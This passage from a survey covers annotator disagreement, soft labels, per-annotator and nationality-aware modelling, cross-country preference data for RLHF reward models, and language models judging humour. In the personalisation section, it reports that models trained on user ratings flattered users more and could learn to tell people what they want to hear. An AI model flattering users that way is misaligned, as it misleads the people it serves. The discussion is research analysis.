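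In practice, a system can't get close to 0 on Task A just by predicting public opinion accurately. If 30% of all potential annotators would call a reply ironic, the share among five of them will differ from 30% by 17 percentage points on average. A system that predicted 0.3 would therefore have an average distance of about 0.35. To do better, it would need information about the five people who voted.

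The organisers provided two baselines. One answered at random, and the other always gave the most common answer in the training data (in Task A, the most common soft label).

### Results on irony

| System | Information about annotators | Distance from soft label | Individual votes wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opt-ICL | Past votes and traits | 0.422 | 28.9% |
| PromotionGo | None | 0.428 | did not enter |
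| McMaster | Traits, including nationality | 0.439 | 31.1% |
| DeMeVa | Ten past votes per person | 0.469 | 30.0% |
| Most common answer | None | 0.518 | 31.6% |
| Random answer | None | 0.687 | 49.9% |

The overall winner was Opt-ICL, by Sorensen and Choi. They first trained a language model on more than 40 datasets in which answers vary, including coin flips, baby names and posts from an online debating forum (*Opt-ICL at LeWiDi-2025*, 2025). They then trained it on each competition dataset. To predict someone's vote, they gave it as many of that person's earlier votes as possible, followed by the new text.

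DeMeVa came second overall with a simpler method. According to *DeMeVa at LeWiDi-2025* (2025), the team gave a language model examples of an annotator's past answers, asked it to predict that person's answer to a new text, and combined the predictions into a soft label.

Predicting individual votes on irony was very hard. Opt-ICL was right 71.1% of the time, while always answering "not ironic" would have been right 68.4%. Opt-ICL was the only system to beat that baseline by a statistically significant margin.

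PromotionGo tied with Opt-ICL for first place on the soft labels without using any information about the annotators. Its developers trained it to minimise the Manhattan distance, added translated and reworded copies of the texts, and averaged several models. Knowing who the annotators were therefore seems to have helped little in estimating how divided people will be over a reply.

DeMeVa was joint second on individual votes but only joint sixth on soft labels, perhaps because it built them from yes-or-no guesses. If each of five annotators has a 30% chance of calling a reply ironic, the best guess for each is "not ironic", so the predicted share of "ironic" votes is 0. The average distance from the actual soft label is then 0.6, compared with 0.35 for predicting a share of 0.3.

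The organisers suggest that MultiPICo's large number of annotators made individual votes hard to predict. But the sarcasm corpus had more annotators and far fewer labels from each, and Opt-ICL's average error on it was about 0.8 points on the six-point scale, compared with 1.2 for always predicting the most common answer. A few scores on a scale can reveal more about an annotator than a few yes-or-no votes, such as a tendency to score high or low. Always predicting the most common score may also be an especially weak baseline on a scale.

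Systems did much better on the two small datasets, where the same four people labelled everything and explained their answers. On VariErr NLI, the best system had an error rate of 12.4%, compared with 34.5% for predicting the most common answer. The leading systems all used the written explanations, which humour datasets rarely include.

### Training on soft labels

A model trained on soft labels learns to predict the spread of votes. For each text it produces a probability for every label, and training adjusts it to reduce the cross-entropy between those probabilities and the annotators' votes:

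loss = −Σ (share of annotators choosing the label) × log(model's probability for the label)

For the reply that two of five annotators called ironic, the soft label is 0.4. If the model gives "ironic" a probability of 0.1, the loss is −(0.4 × log 0.1 + 0.6 × log 0.9) = 0.98, using natural logarithms. At a probability of 0.4 the loss is 0.67, the lowest possible value for this reply. With the hard label "not ironic", the loss at 0.1 would be only 0.11 and would keep falling as the probability approached zero, so training would push the model towards certainty in an answer that two of the five annotators rejected.

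In *Perspectives in Play* (2025), Muscato, Passaro and colleagues compared the two kinds of training on EPIC, the English part of MultiPICo. With the language model RoBERTa, soft labels reduced the Jensen–Shannon divergence between predicted and human distributions from 0.655 to 0.134, where 0 means they are identical. They also raised macro-F1, which gives the ironic and non-ironic labels equal weight, from 66.8 to 69.4. Accuracy in predicting the majority label fell from 79.1% to 74.4%, roughly the accuracy of labelling every reply "not ironic". With the older model BERT, soft labels improved all three measures.

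Soft labels suit a developer who wants to know how divisive a joke will be, but they can't show who will object to it because they don't record which annotators gave which answer.

### Modelling each annotator

A common design for predicting individual annotators' labels combines a shared language model with a small separate layer for each annotator. The language model turns a text into a vector (a list of numbers), and each annotator's layer turns that vector into that person's predicted label. Everyone's labels help train the shared model, but only an annotator's own labels train their layer, so someone who labelled very few texts has a poorly trained layer.

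*Capturing Perspectives of Crowdsourced Annotators in Subjective Learning Tasks* (Mokhberian, Marmarelis and colleagues, 2023) proposed learning a vector for each annotator. The method, AART, starts with random annotator vectors. To predict an annotator's label for a text, it adds the annotator's vector to the text's vector and passes the sum to a classifier shared by all annotators. Training improves the predictions, keeps the annotator vectors small, and moves two annotators' vectors closer together when those annotators give a text the same label.

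If the shared classifier is a single linear layer, as the paper's description suggests, adding an annotator's vector can capture only leniency, meaning how readily that person answers "ironic". The classifier computes a weighted sum, and the vector adds the same constant to that sum for every text the person labels. A separate layer for each annotator can also capture taste, because it can give more weight to exaggeration for one person and to swearing for another, but it has to learn hundreds of weights from roughly 100 training votes per person in EPIC.

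A third design reduces the number of parameters to train. In *Hypernetworks for Perspectivist Adaptation*, Ignatev, Paperno and Poesio (2025) left the language model unchanged and trained a small second network, a hypernetwork, to produce adjustments to the model for each annotator. This required training about 5.6 million parameters, compared with more than 9 billion for training a separate copy of RoBERTa for each of EPIC's 74 annotators.

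The table shows how well each design predicted individual votes in EPIC.

| Training method | F1, averaged over annotators | F1, all votes together | Correlation with actual disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority labels | 58.6 | 60.2 | not applicable |
| One output per annotator | 57.3 | 66.8 | 0.23 |
| Learned vectors (AART) | 59.7 | 66.2 | 0.20 |
| Hypernetwork | 53.2 | 65.1 | 0.28 |

All three designs beat majority labels by 5 to 7 points when the researchers scored all the votes together. But when they calculated F1 for each annotator separately and averaged the results, only AART was ahead, by about one point, which is within the variation between training runs.

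The models may have learned much more about how readily each annotator says "ironic" than about which replies each one finds ironic. Suppose Ann calls half of all replies ironic and Ben calls hardly any ironic. A model that predicts "ironic" more often for Ann will score better across all votes together, even if it is no better at predicting which replies she finds ironic.

The case for modelling individuals is stronger for offensive language. On a set of tweets about American politics and the pandemic, the hypernetwork raised the average F1 per annotator from 66.8 to 70.2 and the F1 for all votes from 72.0 to 78.1. AART did nearly as well.

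### Grouping annotators by agreement

Researchers can reduce the problem of having few labels per person by training on groups of annotators. The groups need not be demographic. For their 2026 study, Belay and colleagues formed them from the labels alone:

1. For each pair of annotators, find the texts that both labelled and calculate their agreement, using Cohen's kappa where each text has a single label.
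2. Subtract the agreement from 1 to get a distance, so that people who often agree are close together.
3. Use k-means, a standard clustering method, to divide the annotators into a few groups, usually three.
4. Take the majority label within each group and train a model to predict the groups' labels.
5. Combine the predictions by majority vote.

They applied this to 15 datasets of sentiment, emotion and hate speech, mostly in African languages. Eleven people had labelled the sentiment data in Nigerian Pidgin, but one supplied 7,982 labels and another only 676. Separate models for the 11 annotators reached a combined macro-F1 of 24.0. Separate models for three clusters of annotators reached 51.4, and a single model with an output for each cluster reached 71.8. A model trained on majority labels scored 23.5.

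That last score suggests that the baseline failed to learn the task. About 55% of the texts were negative, and a program that labelled every text "negative" would score 23.7. The majority-label models for Mozambican Portuguese sentiment and English hate speech also scored almost exactly what a program would get by always giving the most common label. The three largest gains from clustering, of 48, 40 and 26 points, were over these three baselines.

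In each of the other 12 datasets, the best of three clustered designs beat training on majority labels by between 1 and 21 points. Choosing the best of three after seeing the results exaggerates the advantage, but clustering probably helps when annotators contribute very unequal amounts. The study doesn't show that clustering preserves minority opinions, because Belay and colleagues scored all the models against majority labels.

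One of the 15 datasets was GoEmotions, where clustering raised F1 from 46.0 to between 50 and 60, depending on the design. Its 82 raters all came from India, so differences between countries can't explain the gain.

Clustering MultiPICo's annotators and comparing the clusters with the annotators' nationalities would be a more direct test, and Casola and colleagues planned something similar. However, the data may be too sparse. If the researchers assigned English texts at random, two annotators would have only about 12 in common, and a kappa based on 12 texts typically has a standard error of around 0.3.

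### Whether nationality helps prediction

The ecological fallacy is judging an individual by the average of their group. In D3CODE, for example, raters in the Arab Culture region gave the highest scores on average, but many of them were probably more lenient than a typical rater in Oceania.

Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues (2023), in *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation*, tested whether using annotators' group membership improves predictions of their individual labels. They used toxicity ratings from 5,002 annotators and a model with a separate output for each annotator. Between the language model and those outputs, they inserted a layer for each gender, age group, level of education or sexual orientation. For comparison, they also assigned annotators to groups at random.

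Adding layers for annotators' real groups didn't help the model's predictions. For women, macro-F1 was 62.2 without group layers, 62.3 with real gender groups and 62.4 with random ones. No difference was statistically significant for any trait.

The groups may still judge toxicity differently. The model had already learned from roughly 17 of each person's own ratings, and gender may add no information beyond those ratings. All the annotators were from the United States, so the study couldn't test nationality.

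Group membership should matter more when a model has no earlier labels from the annotator. Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Demographics*, examined this case with five datasets and the language model Llama 3. They trained versions of the model on the text alone, on the text with the annotator's age, gender, race and education, or on the text with the annotator's ID number.

For annotators in the training data, the traits improved predictions a little and the identification number improved them much more. Adding the traits to the number made no real difference. For new annotators, neither noticeably improved on the text alone. The traits had mainly helped with people whose combination of traits was unique, so the model had in effect used them to identify individuals. Meaney's models for HaHackathon had shown a similar pattern with detailed descriptions of raters.

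In the 2025 competition, the McMaster team gave a RoBERTa model annotators' traits, and nationality and ethnicity improved its predictions most. But its error rate on individual irony votes, 31.1%, was not significantly better than that from always predicting the most common answer. In tests of Opt-ICL, demographic traits made a negligible difference, while examples of a person's votes helped a great deal.

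McMaster's model may also have used nationality to help identify individual annotators. Five nationalities, four generations and two genders make 40 possible combinations for the 74 English-language annotators, or fewer than two people per combination on average. The competition included no new annotators, so its results can't distinguish this effect from a real national pattern.

Nationality could still help with some texts. Orlikowski and colleagues expect group layers to be more useful for texts about the groups, because earlier research found, for example, that LGBTQ annotators rated homophobic comments as more toxic than other annotators did. Similarly, a country's citizens might rate jokes about it differently from foreigners, and an average over all kinds of text would hide this difference.

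A better test would be to train a model on the ratings of some raters from each country, with and without their nationality, and then predict the ratings of other raters. D3CODE looks large enough for this, with 4,309 raters. Adding nationality would probably help only slightly, because country and region together account for just 3.6% of the variation in D3CODE's ratings. However, that figure covers only how lenient raters are overall, so a model might gain more from national differences over particular comments.

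### Telling a model to be Indian or Irish

Telling a language model whose view to take requires less computation than training one on individual annotators' labels. Casola and colleagues asked PolyLM, a multilingual model, whether replies in MultiPICo were ironic, then asked again after telling it that it was, for example, Indian or Irish. They compared the answers for each nationality with the majority label among annotators of that nationality.

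| Nationality | F1, plain question | F1, told the nationality |
|---|---|---|
| India | 0.435 | 0.452 |
| Ireland | 0.410 | 0.429 |
| United States | 0.400 | 0.417 |
| Britain | 0.466 | 0.454 |
| Australia | 0.459 | 0.456 |

The instruction raised the score by about 0.02 for three countries and lowered it slightly for two. Each country's test set had only about 250 replies, so chance could easily explain changes of this size.

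PolyLM was also too weak at the task for this to be a good test. Between 26% and 33% of the replies were ironic, depending on which country's labels were used, so a program that called every reply ironic would score between 0.41 and 0.50. PolyLM scored about the same, whether or not it was given a nationality.

In German, naming the nationality raised F1 for Austrian, German and Swiss annotators by 0.03 to 0.05. But stating an age, gender or other trait also raised F1 for almost every group, so the extra wording may have helped regardless of its content. Telling the model that it was Austrian and scoring it against Swiss labels would have helped check this.

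Casola and colleagues also gave PolyLM six replies on which a nationality's annotators had mostly agreed with each other but differed from everyone else. In German, this worked slightly better for all three countries than naming the nationality. In French, where PolyLM had never correctly identified an ironic reply, the six replies raised its F1 from 0 to 0.473 for Canadians and 0.337 for the French. In English, they lowered F1 for four of the five nationalities, most for Australians, from 0.459 to 0.293.

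Such prompting remains unreliable even with more capable models. In *Multi-Perspective LLM Annotations for Valid Analyses in Subjective Tasks*, Mehrotra, Visokay and Gligorić (2026) tested eight models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.2, on ratings of politeness and offensiveness. They wanted to estimate the average rating given by people of a certain age, gender or education, and did not examine nationality.

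For offensiveness, GPT-5.2's estimates for three age groups were wrong by an average of 20.1 percentage points when it was asked a plain question. Telling it whose view to take reduced the error only to 19.7 points. When the researchers used 200 human ratings to correct the estimates, the error fell to 3.9 points. For politeness, the error started at 7.0 points, and the same correction reduced it only to 6.4.

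The same approach could estimate how funny Indians and Americans find a set of jokes on average. It would avoid the ecological fallacy because the aim is to describe each group, not predict any one member's ratings. It would still need ratings from real people in both countries.

### What individual labels cost

MultiPICo has 94,342 votes on 18,778 replies, and the same number of votes could have covered about five times as many replies with one vote each. More votes per text make soft labels more accurate, while more votes from each person make individual annotators easier to model. A project can get both by having a few people label everything, as VariErr NLI did with four annotators, but four people are too few to represent several countries.

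Training on individual annotators' labels also requires a record that links all of a person's answers. Adding nationality, age and gender to that record may be enough to identify someone on a small panel. Mehrotra and colleagues warn that demographic records could let others re-identify annotators. Clustering annotators by agreement needs only anonymous identifiers, which reduces this risk but prevents researchers from studying nationality.

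Users of a finished system are usually not among its annotators, so the developer has to decide which annotator's predicted label each user gets. Ignatev and colleagues suggest choosing the annotator most similar to the user or falling back on a model that isn't adapted to anyone. A program that recommends jokes could instead start by asking each new user to rate a few.

A content filter that applies one rule to everyone can't personalise its decisions in this way. It can predict many annotators' votes, but it then has to combine them, and a simple majority again favours whichever country has the most annotators. Mokhberian and colleagues describe an alternative called jury learning, in which the developer specifies the make-up of the panel whose predicted votes decide the label. This makes the choice of whose votes count explicit, but the developer still has to decide how many panel members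 come from each country.

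## Preference ratings from several countries in the training of chat models

Developers of chat models such as ChatGPT also have to decide how many ratings to take from each country, because the models learn partly from people's choices between answers. Raters read two or more answers to the same request and mark the one they prefer. A second program, the reward model, learns from these comparisons to score answers, and developers then adjust the chat model so that its answers score higher. Researchers call this procedure reinforcement learning from human feedback.

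### From comparisons to rewards

Reward models usually rely on the Bradley–Terry model, which turns the scores of two answers, r_A and r_B, into the probability that a rater prefers A:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

Equal scores give a 50% probability that a rater prefers A, and a gap of 1 in A's favour gives 73%. Conversely, if a share p of raters prefer A, the gap that fits their choices is ln(p / (1 − p)).

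Suppose raters compare two jokes, A and B. Country X supplies 70% of the comparisons, and its raters prefer A 80% of the time. Country Y supplies the other 30%, and its raters prefer A only 20% of the time. The pooled preference for A is 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.62, so a reward model trained on all the comparisons would learn a reward gap of ln(0.62 / 0.38) = 0.49 between A and B. The gap would be ln(0.8 / 0.2) = 1.39 if the model were trained on X alone and −1.39 if it were trained on Y alone.

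A reward gap of 0.49 matches neither country's preferences, but like a soft label of 0.62, it shows that people disagree. The next stage of training discards that information. A chat model that maximises the pooled reward tells joke A to everyone, although four fifths of the raters in Y prefer B.

Developers usually add a penalty that keeps the chat model close to its starting point, but it may do little to keep the model telling joke B. OpenAI gave the penalty a weight of 0.02 when it trained InstructGPT, the model that preceded ChatGPT. If a model told both jokes equally often before training, the optimal solution at that weight would favour A by odds of e^(0.49/0.02), or more than 40 billion to one. Real training moves the model towards that solution but stops well short of it.

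Pooling also counts votes without regard to how strongly each country leans. If raters in Y preferred B 99% of the time, the pooled preference for A would still be 56%, so A would win. Averaging the two countries' own reward gaps, weighted by their share of the data, would give 0.7 × 1.39 − 0.3 × 4.60 = −0.41, and B would win. However, a larger gap may only mean that more people lean the same way, not that they feel more strongly.

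The example assumes that the request contains no clue to the user's country. A reward model scores an answer together with the request, so it could learn different preferences for requests in Hindi and in English. But "Tell me a joke", typed in English, could come from either country.

### The InstructGPT labellers

OpenAI published some figures on its raters' nationalities in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022). It hired about 40 contractors through the freelance website Upwork and the labelling company Scale AI. They ranked four to nine answers to each request, which gave 6 to 36 pairs to compare.

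Nineteen of the contractors, less than half the team, answered a voluntary survey. The published results list 22% as Filipino, 22% as Bangladeshi, 17% as American and 5% for each of seven other nationalities. These percentages fit 18 answers: four Filipinos, four Bangladeshis, three Americans, and one person each from Albania, Brazil, Canada, Colombia, India, Uruguay and Zimbabwe. Ouyang and colleagues describe the labellers as mostly from the United States or Southeast Asia, but Americans and Filipinos make up only seven of the 18.

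OpenAI chose InstructGPT's contractors partly for how well their rankings matched its own researchers' rankings, with a rough cut-off of 75% agreement. It then gave them detailed instructions and asked them to judge what the user wanted. In Röttger and colleagues' terms, this was mostly prescriptive annotation, which leaves less room for raters' own preferences, so the contractors' nationalities do not show that InstructGPT learned Filipino and Bangladeshi tastes. Ouyang and colleagues describe the result as alignment with their labellers and researchers rather than with human values in general.

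They also tested whether the reward model depended on particular labellers, by training it on four fifths of them and testing it on the rest. It predicted 69.6% of the new labellers' choices, compared with 72.4% for labellers it had learned from. The drop is small, but there were at most a few people of each nationality, so the test could not show whether a model trained on Filipinos' rankings would predict Americans' rankings.

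The mix of annotators' nationalities can change quickly between projects. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), an earlier OpenAI paper, describes its labellers as more likely to be White and American. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) reports that OpenAI's users in 193 countries could give feedback on answers by January 2024. The number who do so probably varies a lot by country.

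### PRISM

Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) included raters' backgrounds in the data for *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*. They recruited 1,500 English speakers through Prolific, including 300 each from Britain and the United States, matched to the census by age, gender and ethnicity. They recruited most of the rest separately in 33 other countries. Participants were born in 75 countries.

Each participant chose the subjects of up to six conversations: two on anything, two on something that mattered to them, and two on something controversial where they lived. Up to four of 21 chat models answered the opening request in about 50 words or fewer, and the participant rated each answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The software recorded each rating as a score from 1 to 100, which participants did not see.

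Turning these scores into comparisons removes differences in leniency. *PEBS* (2026) keeps the scores and estimates a correction for how each PRISM participant uses the scale.

Kirk and colleagues ranked the models in each region by how often each one's answers beat the others'. Llama 7B ranked seven places lower among participants in Asia than overall, Mistral 7B ranked seven places higher in Africa, and PaLM 2 ranked four places lower in the United States. These are among the largest of many shifts, and rankings based on random samples of 100 people were also unstable. Shuffling participants between regions, as Lee and colleagues shuffled votes between countries, would show how often a model moves seven places by chance.

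The subjects of conversation also differed by region, and Americans asked about abortion more often than participants from any other region. The rankings changed with the type of conversation. Kirk and colleagues balanced the three types before comparing regions, but a model could still do badly in one region because people there asked about subjects it handles poorly.

People within the same country disagreed a great deal. In the American sample, the model chosen most often would be a participant's favourite out of four only 45% of the time, compared with 25% by chance.

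### Community Alignment

PRISM participants could choose only among the answers that the models produced. Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, argue that this restriction hides many differences between people. In their example, a user writes about struggling with a loss. Some people would like a reply that affirms their faith and others a secular one, but if every candidate is secular, a religious user's choice doesn't reveal that preference. Similarly, if all four candidates are American-style puns, an Indian rater who likes a different kind of comedy can only choose among the puns.

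The researchers, most of them at Meta, first surveyed 15,000 people in nationally representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person saw 20 of 60 everyday requests in a local language, with four answers to each. Three of the answers were curated to differ in values, for example one traditional, one secular and one balanced, and the fourth was a chat model's default answer.

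In all five countries, average scores clustered around "balanced", with many people on every side. The 21 chat models tested on the same requests leaned almost entirely towards secular answers and answers that emphasise individual self-expression. Their English answers covered the preferences of only 41% of people.

The spread within each country is partly noise, because each person saw only about seven requests on each of the two main value dimensions. Picking at random among the three curated answers would give scores with a standard deviation of about 0.15 on a scale from 0 to 1, so people with no preferences would also be scattered on every side of the centre. The models' scores are steadier because they average over about three times as many requests. But noise does not explain why the models' scores all deviate from the centre in the same direction.

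To get more varied candidates, Zhang and colleagues asked a single model to write four answers that represent diverse values. On average, the share of sets with at least one traditional answer rose from 15% to 60%. They used this method to build Community Alignment, a dataset of 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 annotators from the same five countries. Two thirds of the comparisons are in languages other than English. At least ten people judged each of 2,582 requests, which allows direct comparisons between raters, unlike in PRISM, where each request had only one rater.

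Neither project gives a simple figure for how much of the variation in preferences lies between countries. The nearest estimate comes from *From Chatbots to Confidants* (2026), a survey of attitudes to using chatbots for emotional support, in which country accounted for 4.2% to 6.1% of the variation after allowing for demographic differences. This is slightly more than the 3.6% for country and region in D3CODE's offensiveness ratings, although attitudes to a product differ from preferences between answers.

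### What reward models learn from the ratings

A reward model can predict raters' choices without learning what the raters value. Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026), in *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, trained reward models on 25 selections of users from each of the two datasets. They compared how confidently the models picked the preferred answer in comparisons that were in the training data and in comparisons that were not. In PRISM, the reward models relied heavily on which chat model had written an answer, which they could identify from its style. They also overused simple clues such as length.

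In Community Alignment, the reward models did much worse on new comparisons by people with at most a secondary education. These people did not differ noticeably from others in their English or subjects, but nearly all of them had joined in a second wave of recruitment. The effect of country could likewise be confused with that of recruitment. For example, a model trained on CREHate could learn the habits of people on Tictag, its Singaporean recruitment platform, as if they were those of Singaporeans in general.

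Oh, Deepak and colleagues (2026) trained separate reward models for seven PRISM countries in *Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models*. The table shows how often each model correctly predicted the choices of other participants from the same country. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. SCPO is the researchers' own method.

| Country | General reward model | Further trained on the country's choices | SCPO |
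|---|---|---|---|
| Australia | 59.6% | 59.9% | 60.3% |
| Canada | 60.4% | 63.6% | 66.1% |
| Chile | 54.5% | 60.0% | 59.9% |
| Israel | 63.0% | 66.0% | 67.8% |
| Mexico | 51.6% | 60.9% | 63.4% |
| New Zealand | 56.6% | 62.6% | 62.3% |
| South Africa | 64.1% | 61.8% | 64.2% |
| Average | 58.6% | 62.1% | 63.4% |

Training on a country's own choices helped by 3.6 points on average. Some of that gain probably has nothing to do with the country, because any PRISM data would teach a reward model to judge 50-word answers from those 21 chat models. Testing a model trained on Mexicans' choices against Chileans' choices would give an idea of how much of the gain is specific to Mexico.

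SCPO gives less weight to choices that strongly conflict with the general reward model's scores. Oh and colleagues reason that such choices are more likely to be mistakes or extreme views. That may be so, but the method also weakens a country's preferences where they differ most from everyone else's. In the joke example, the pooled reward model scores A 0.49 higher than B. At the method's simplest weighting, each vote for B from country Y would count as 0.61 of a vote, and Y's gap in favour of B would shrink from 1.39 to 0.90.

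Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) point out in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that people often answer questions on which they have no settled opinion. When they removed the most inconsistent annotators from rating data, the majority verdict on harm changed for 18.6% of prompts. If one country's raters are less consistent than another's, for instance because they work in a second language, a reward model may treat their inconsistency as a national preference.

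Reward models trained for particular cultures can still be useful. In *CRISP* (2026), two small models trained on examples of culturally appropriate behaviour picked appropriate answers better than much larger general reward models did. Appropriateness depends on norms that people in a culture largely know, so it should be easier for a model to learn than what they find funny.

General reward models also seem to have similar biases. *Reward Model Perspectives* (2025) compared several models with survey answers from different social groups and found that the models ranked the groups in much the same order, with an average correlation of 0.67 on one set of questions.

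### Volunteers from 87 countries

*NLPositionality* (Santy, Liang and colleagues, 2023) compares existing datasets and models with the judgments of people around the world. Through LabintheWild, a website where people take part in experiments to learn about themselves, 1,096 volunteers from 87 countries judged 300 everyday actions for social acceptability or 300 texts for hate speech. The researchers then calculated the correlation between each group of volunteers' average judgments and the original labels or a model's answers.

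Santy and colleagues conclude that the datasets and models align best with Western, White, college-educated and younger people. On social acceptability, the original labels correlated at 0.76 with the ratings of volunteers from English-speaking countries and at 0.45 with those of Latin Americans. For GPT-4's answers, the correlations were 0.74 and 0.47.

The gap may be mostly due to the number of volunteers. Those from English-speaking countries gave 8,289 judgments, or about 28 per action, while Latin Americans gave 281, or about one. The Spearman-Brown formula, applied to the published alphas of 0.51 and 0.33, gives reliabilities of roughly 0.97 and 0.33 for the two groups' averages. If both groups agreed equally well with the labels, the first group's correlation of 0.76 would imply a correlation of 0.76 × √(0.33 / 0.97) = 0.44 for the second, close to the actual 0.45.

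Volunteers from the "Confucian" group of countries reached 0.75 with fewer than two judgments per action, whereas the same calculation predicts about 0.58. The calculation is rough, especially for small groups, but it suggests that the ranking of regions on social acceptability is not good evidence of a Western bias. Drawing equal numbers of judgments from each region before calculating the correlations would be a simple improvement.

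### Choosing whose preferences to follow

Even with perfect measurements, developers would have to decide what to do about differences between countries. The table shows what four policies would achieve in the joke example if 70% of users live in X and 30% in Y.

| Policy | Users in X who hear the joke they prefer | Users in Y | All users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joke A for everyone | 80% | 20% | 62% |
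| A in X, B in Y | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Each user's own favourite | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| The best result for the worse-served country | 50% | 50% | 50% |

### One pooled model

The best evidence for pooling comes from *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026), an experiment with PRISM's participants two years later. In it, 530 of them, from 52 countries, talked to four models without knowing which was which. The first was an unmodified Llama model. The second was trained further on everyone's pooled PRISM choices, and the third on both the pooled choices and each participant's own. The fourth was given a written description of the participant.

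Participants picked the pooled model's first answer 28.5% of the time and the unmodified model's 22.0%. After full conversations, they rated the pooled model 4.3 points higher on a 100-point scale. Feedback from a varied group therefore improved the model for the average participant, although much of the advantage came from longer answers.

An average of this kind can hide a country that did worse. In the joke example, pooling gives 80% of users in Y the joke they like less, only because X supplied more of the data. Reweighting the comparisons to match the real user population would be fairer, but it wouldn't help Y if most users live in X. If the two countries counted equally, the reward gap would be zero, and an irrelevant feature such as length might decide which joke the model tells.

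The same thing can happen within a country. Kirk and colleagues simulated groups of 100 Americans choosing one chat model for everybody. When all 100 were White, the average American did slightly better than with a representative group, but non-White Americans did worse.

### A version for each country

Country-specific models look very good in the table because the example assumes large differences between the countries. If 55% of people in X and 45% in Y preferred joke A, separate versions would satisfy 55% of users and a pooled model 52%. Most measured national differences in taste and offence look more like these smaller ones.

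Agarwal, Shukla and colleagues (2026) applied the approach to values in *PLURAL*. They used language models to turn answers from a values survey, with 100 respondents from each of 20 countries, into about 500,000 comparisons between pairs of answers. They then trained separate versions of a Llama model for India, Brazil, Japan, Malaysia and Zimbabwe. Training reduced each version's error in matching its country's profile from a separate study of cultural values, by between 15.7% for Japan and 27.7% for India. Simply telling the model the user's country reduced the error by at most 6.3%.

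The five versions kept only about 18% of the variation between the countries' real profiles, so much of the improvement could be a shift that all five shared. Testing the Indian version against Japan's profile would help settle this.

People in India and Japan also chose the trained versions' answers over the original model's about 70% of the time, while the result in Brazil was not significant. The researchers had asked them which answer was more typical of their country's values, not which they preferred, so an answer that caricatured Indian values could be chosen often even if it irritated most Indians.

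The main danger of country-specific behaviour is that a model may guess wrongly about an individual. An engineer from Chennai who lives in Texas would get either American jokes because of her location or Indian ones because of her passport, and neither might suit her. A wrong guess is also more insulting than a generic answer because it treats her as a typical member of a group. Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge the risk of stereotyping but also warn that ignoring national tendencies would obscure real cultural differences.

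Users may find such adjustments hard to notice. *When Who You Are Can Change the Code You Get* (2026) found that models writing code for users with stated backgrounds mentioned the user's nationality much more often in their reasoning than in their answers. *Whose Norms?* (2026) reports that models from Mistral and DeepSeek already mostly followed a culture's norms over a person's own preference, regardless of the age or gender stated in the prompt.

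Following national values can also mean endorsing unequal treatment. Where survey respondents said men have more right to a job than women, Agarwal and colleagues generated answers that defend this view, and they leave it to others to decide whether a model should learn from those answers. A national average would also override the views of the many people in that country who disagree. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) recommends keeping individual responses wherever privacy and licences allow, so that researchers can check whether a model that matches the national average also works for groups within the country.

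### Personalisation

Learning each user's preferences avoids guessing them from nationality, and it suits humour well because individual taste varies so much. So far the gains over pooling are small. In PRISM-X, participants picked the personalised model's first answer 31.8% of the time, compared with 28.5% for the pooled model. They rated the personalised model 5.8 points above the unmodified model, and the pooled model achieved three quarters of that improvement. The personalised model had little data on each person, since PRISM has a median of only 19 comparisons per participant.

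The written descriptions received 17.7% of first choices, fewer than no personalisation did. Kirk and colleagues attribute most of this shortfall to shorter answers. Participants were much happier with methods that learn from ratings they give deliberately than with methods that infer their preferences from personal data.

A bigger problem is that ratings record what people like at the time. Both the pooled and the personalised models flattered users more and acted more like a friend than the unmodified model did, and participants gave higher ratings for both habits. A model that learns one person's preferences in detail could become very good at telling that person what they want to hear. The ratings also leave out other people's interests. Someone who asks for a joke about an ethnic minority may rate a cruel one highly, and the people it mocks have no say in that rating.

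### Protecting the worst-served group

Developers could instead judge a model by the group it serves worst. Oh and colleagues describe one such method, Group Robust Preference Optimization, which minimises the loss (the prediction error) for the group where it is highest. In the joke example, a chat model following this principle would tell each joke half the time. Users in Y would hear their preferred joke 50% of the time instead of 20%, but the overall figure would fall from 62% to 50%. The principle makes more sense when the model can tell a third joke that both countries like fairly well.

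A group's loss can be high because its raters disagree, even when the model serves the group well. If a country's raters prefer answer A to answer B 80% of the time, a reward model that fits them perfectly still has a loss of 0.50, measured with natural logarithms. If another country's raters are evenly split, or click at random, the lowest possible loss is 0.69. Training that gives more weight to groups with higher losses would then concentrate on the second country, where the model cannot improve, and give less weight to the first. Comparing each group's loss with the lowest it could achieve would help avoid this, but estimating that minimum requires many ratings of the same answers.

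The developer also has to choose the groups. If the groups are countries, the rule protects Singapore as a whole but not the Malay minority within it. Smaller groups would protect more people, but each would have fewer raters, so the group with the highest loss would more often be the one with the noisiest data.

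## Language models as judges of humour

A reward model learns from human choices and then scores answers on its own. Researchers now also ask general-purpose chat models to judge jokes, often giving them the same instructions as human raters.

Researchers use language models to judge humour mainly because human judgements take so much time and so many people. For *JEST*, a set of 80 short texts for testing automatic ratings of funniness, Toplyn and Amir wanted to measure the laughter of live audiences, but gave up the idea because it would have taken many performances to audiences of hundreds. *HumorRank* (Ajayi and Mitra, 2026) ranked nine AI systems by the jokes they wrote, using 25,200 comparisons between jokes. One person spending 30 seconds on each comparison would need 210 hours. A language model made them all in about 48 hours of processor time.

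Researchers check a language model's humour judgements by collecting human ratings of some of the same jokes and calculating how closely the model matches them. The result depends on whose ratings they collect. If most people in country A but few in country B find a joke funny, a model that rates it as funny will look accurate when compared with raters from A and inaccurate when compared with raters from B.

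### Ten punchlines and one player

*Cards Against LLMs* (Fettach, Bied and colleagues, 2026) tested five language models on Cards Against Humanity, a party game in which players complete a sentence with a deliberately tasteless punchline. In the online version, a player sees a prompt and ten punchline cards and picks the funniest. The models were Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Google's Gemini 3 Flash, xAI's Grok 4 and the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3.2. Each model played the same 4,947 recorded rounds twice, with the cards in a different random order each time.

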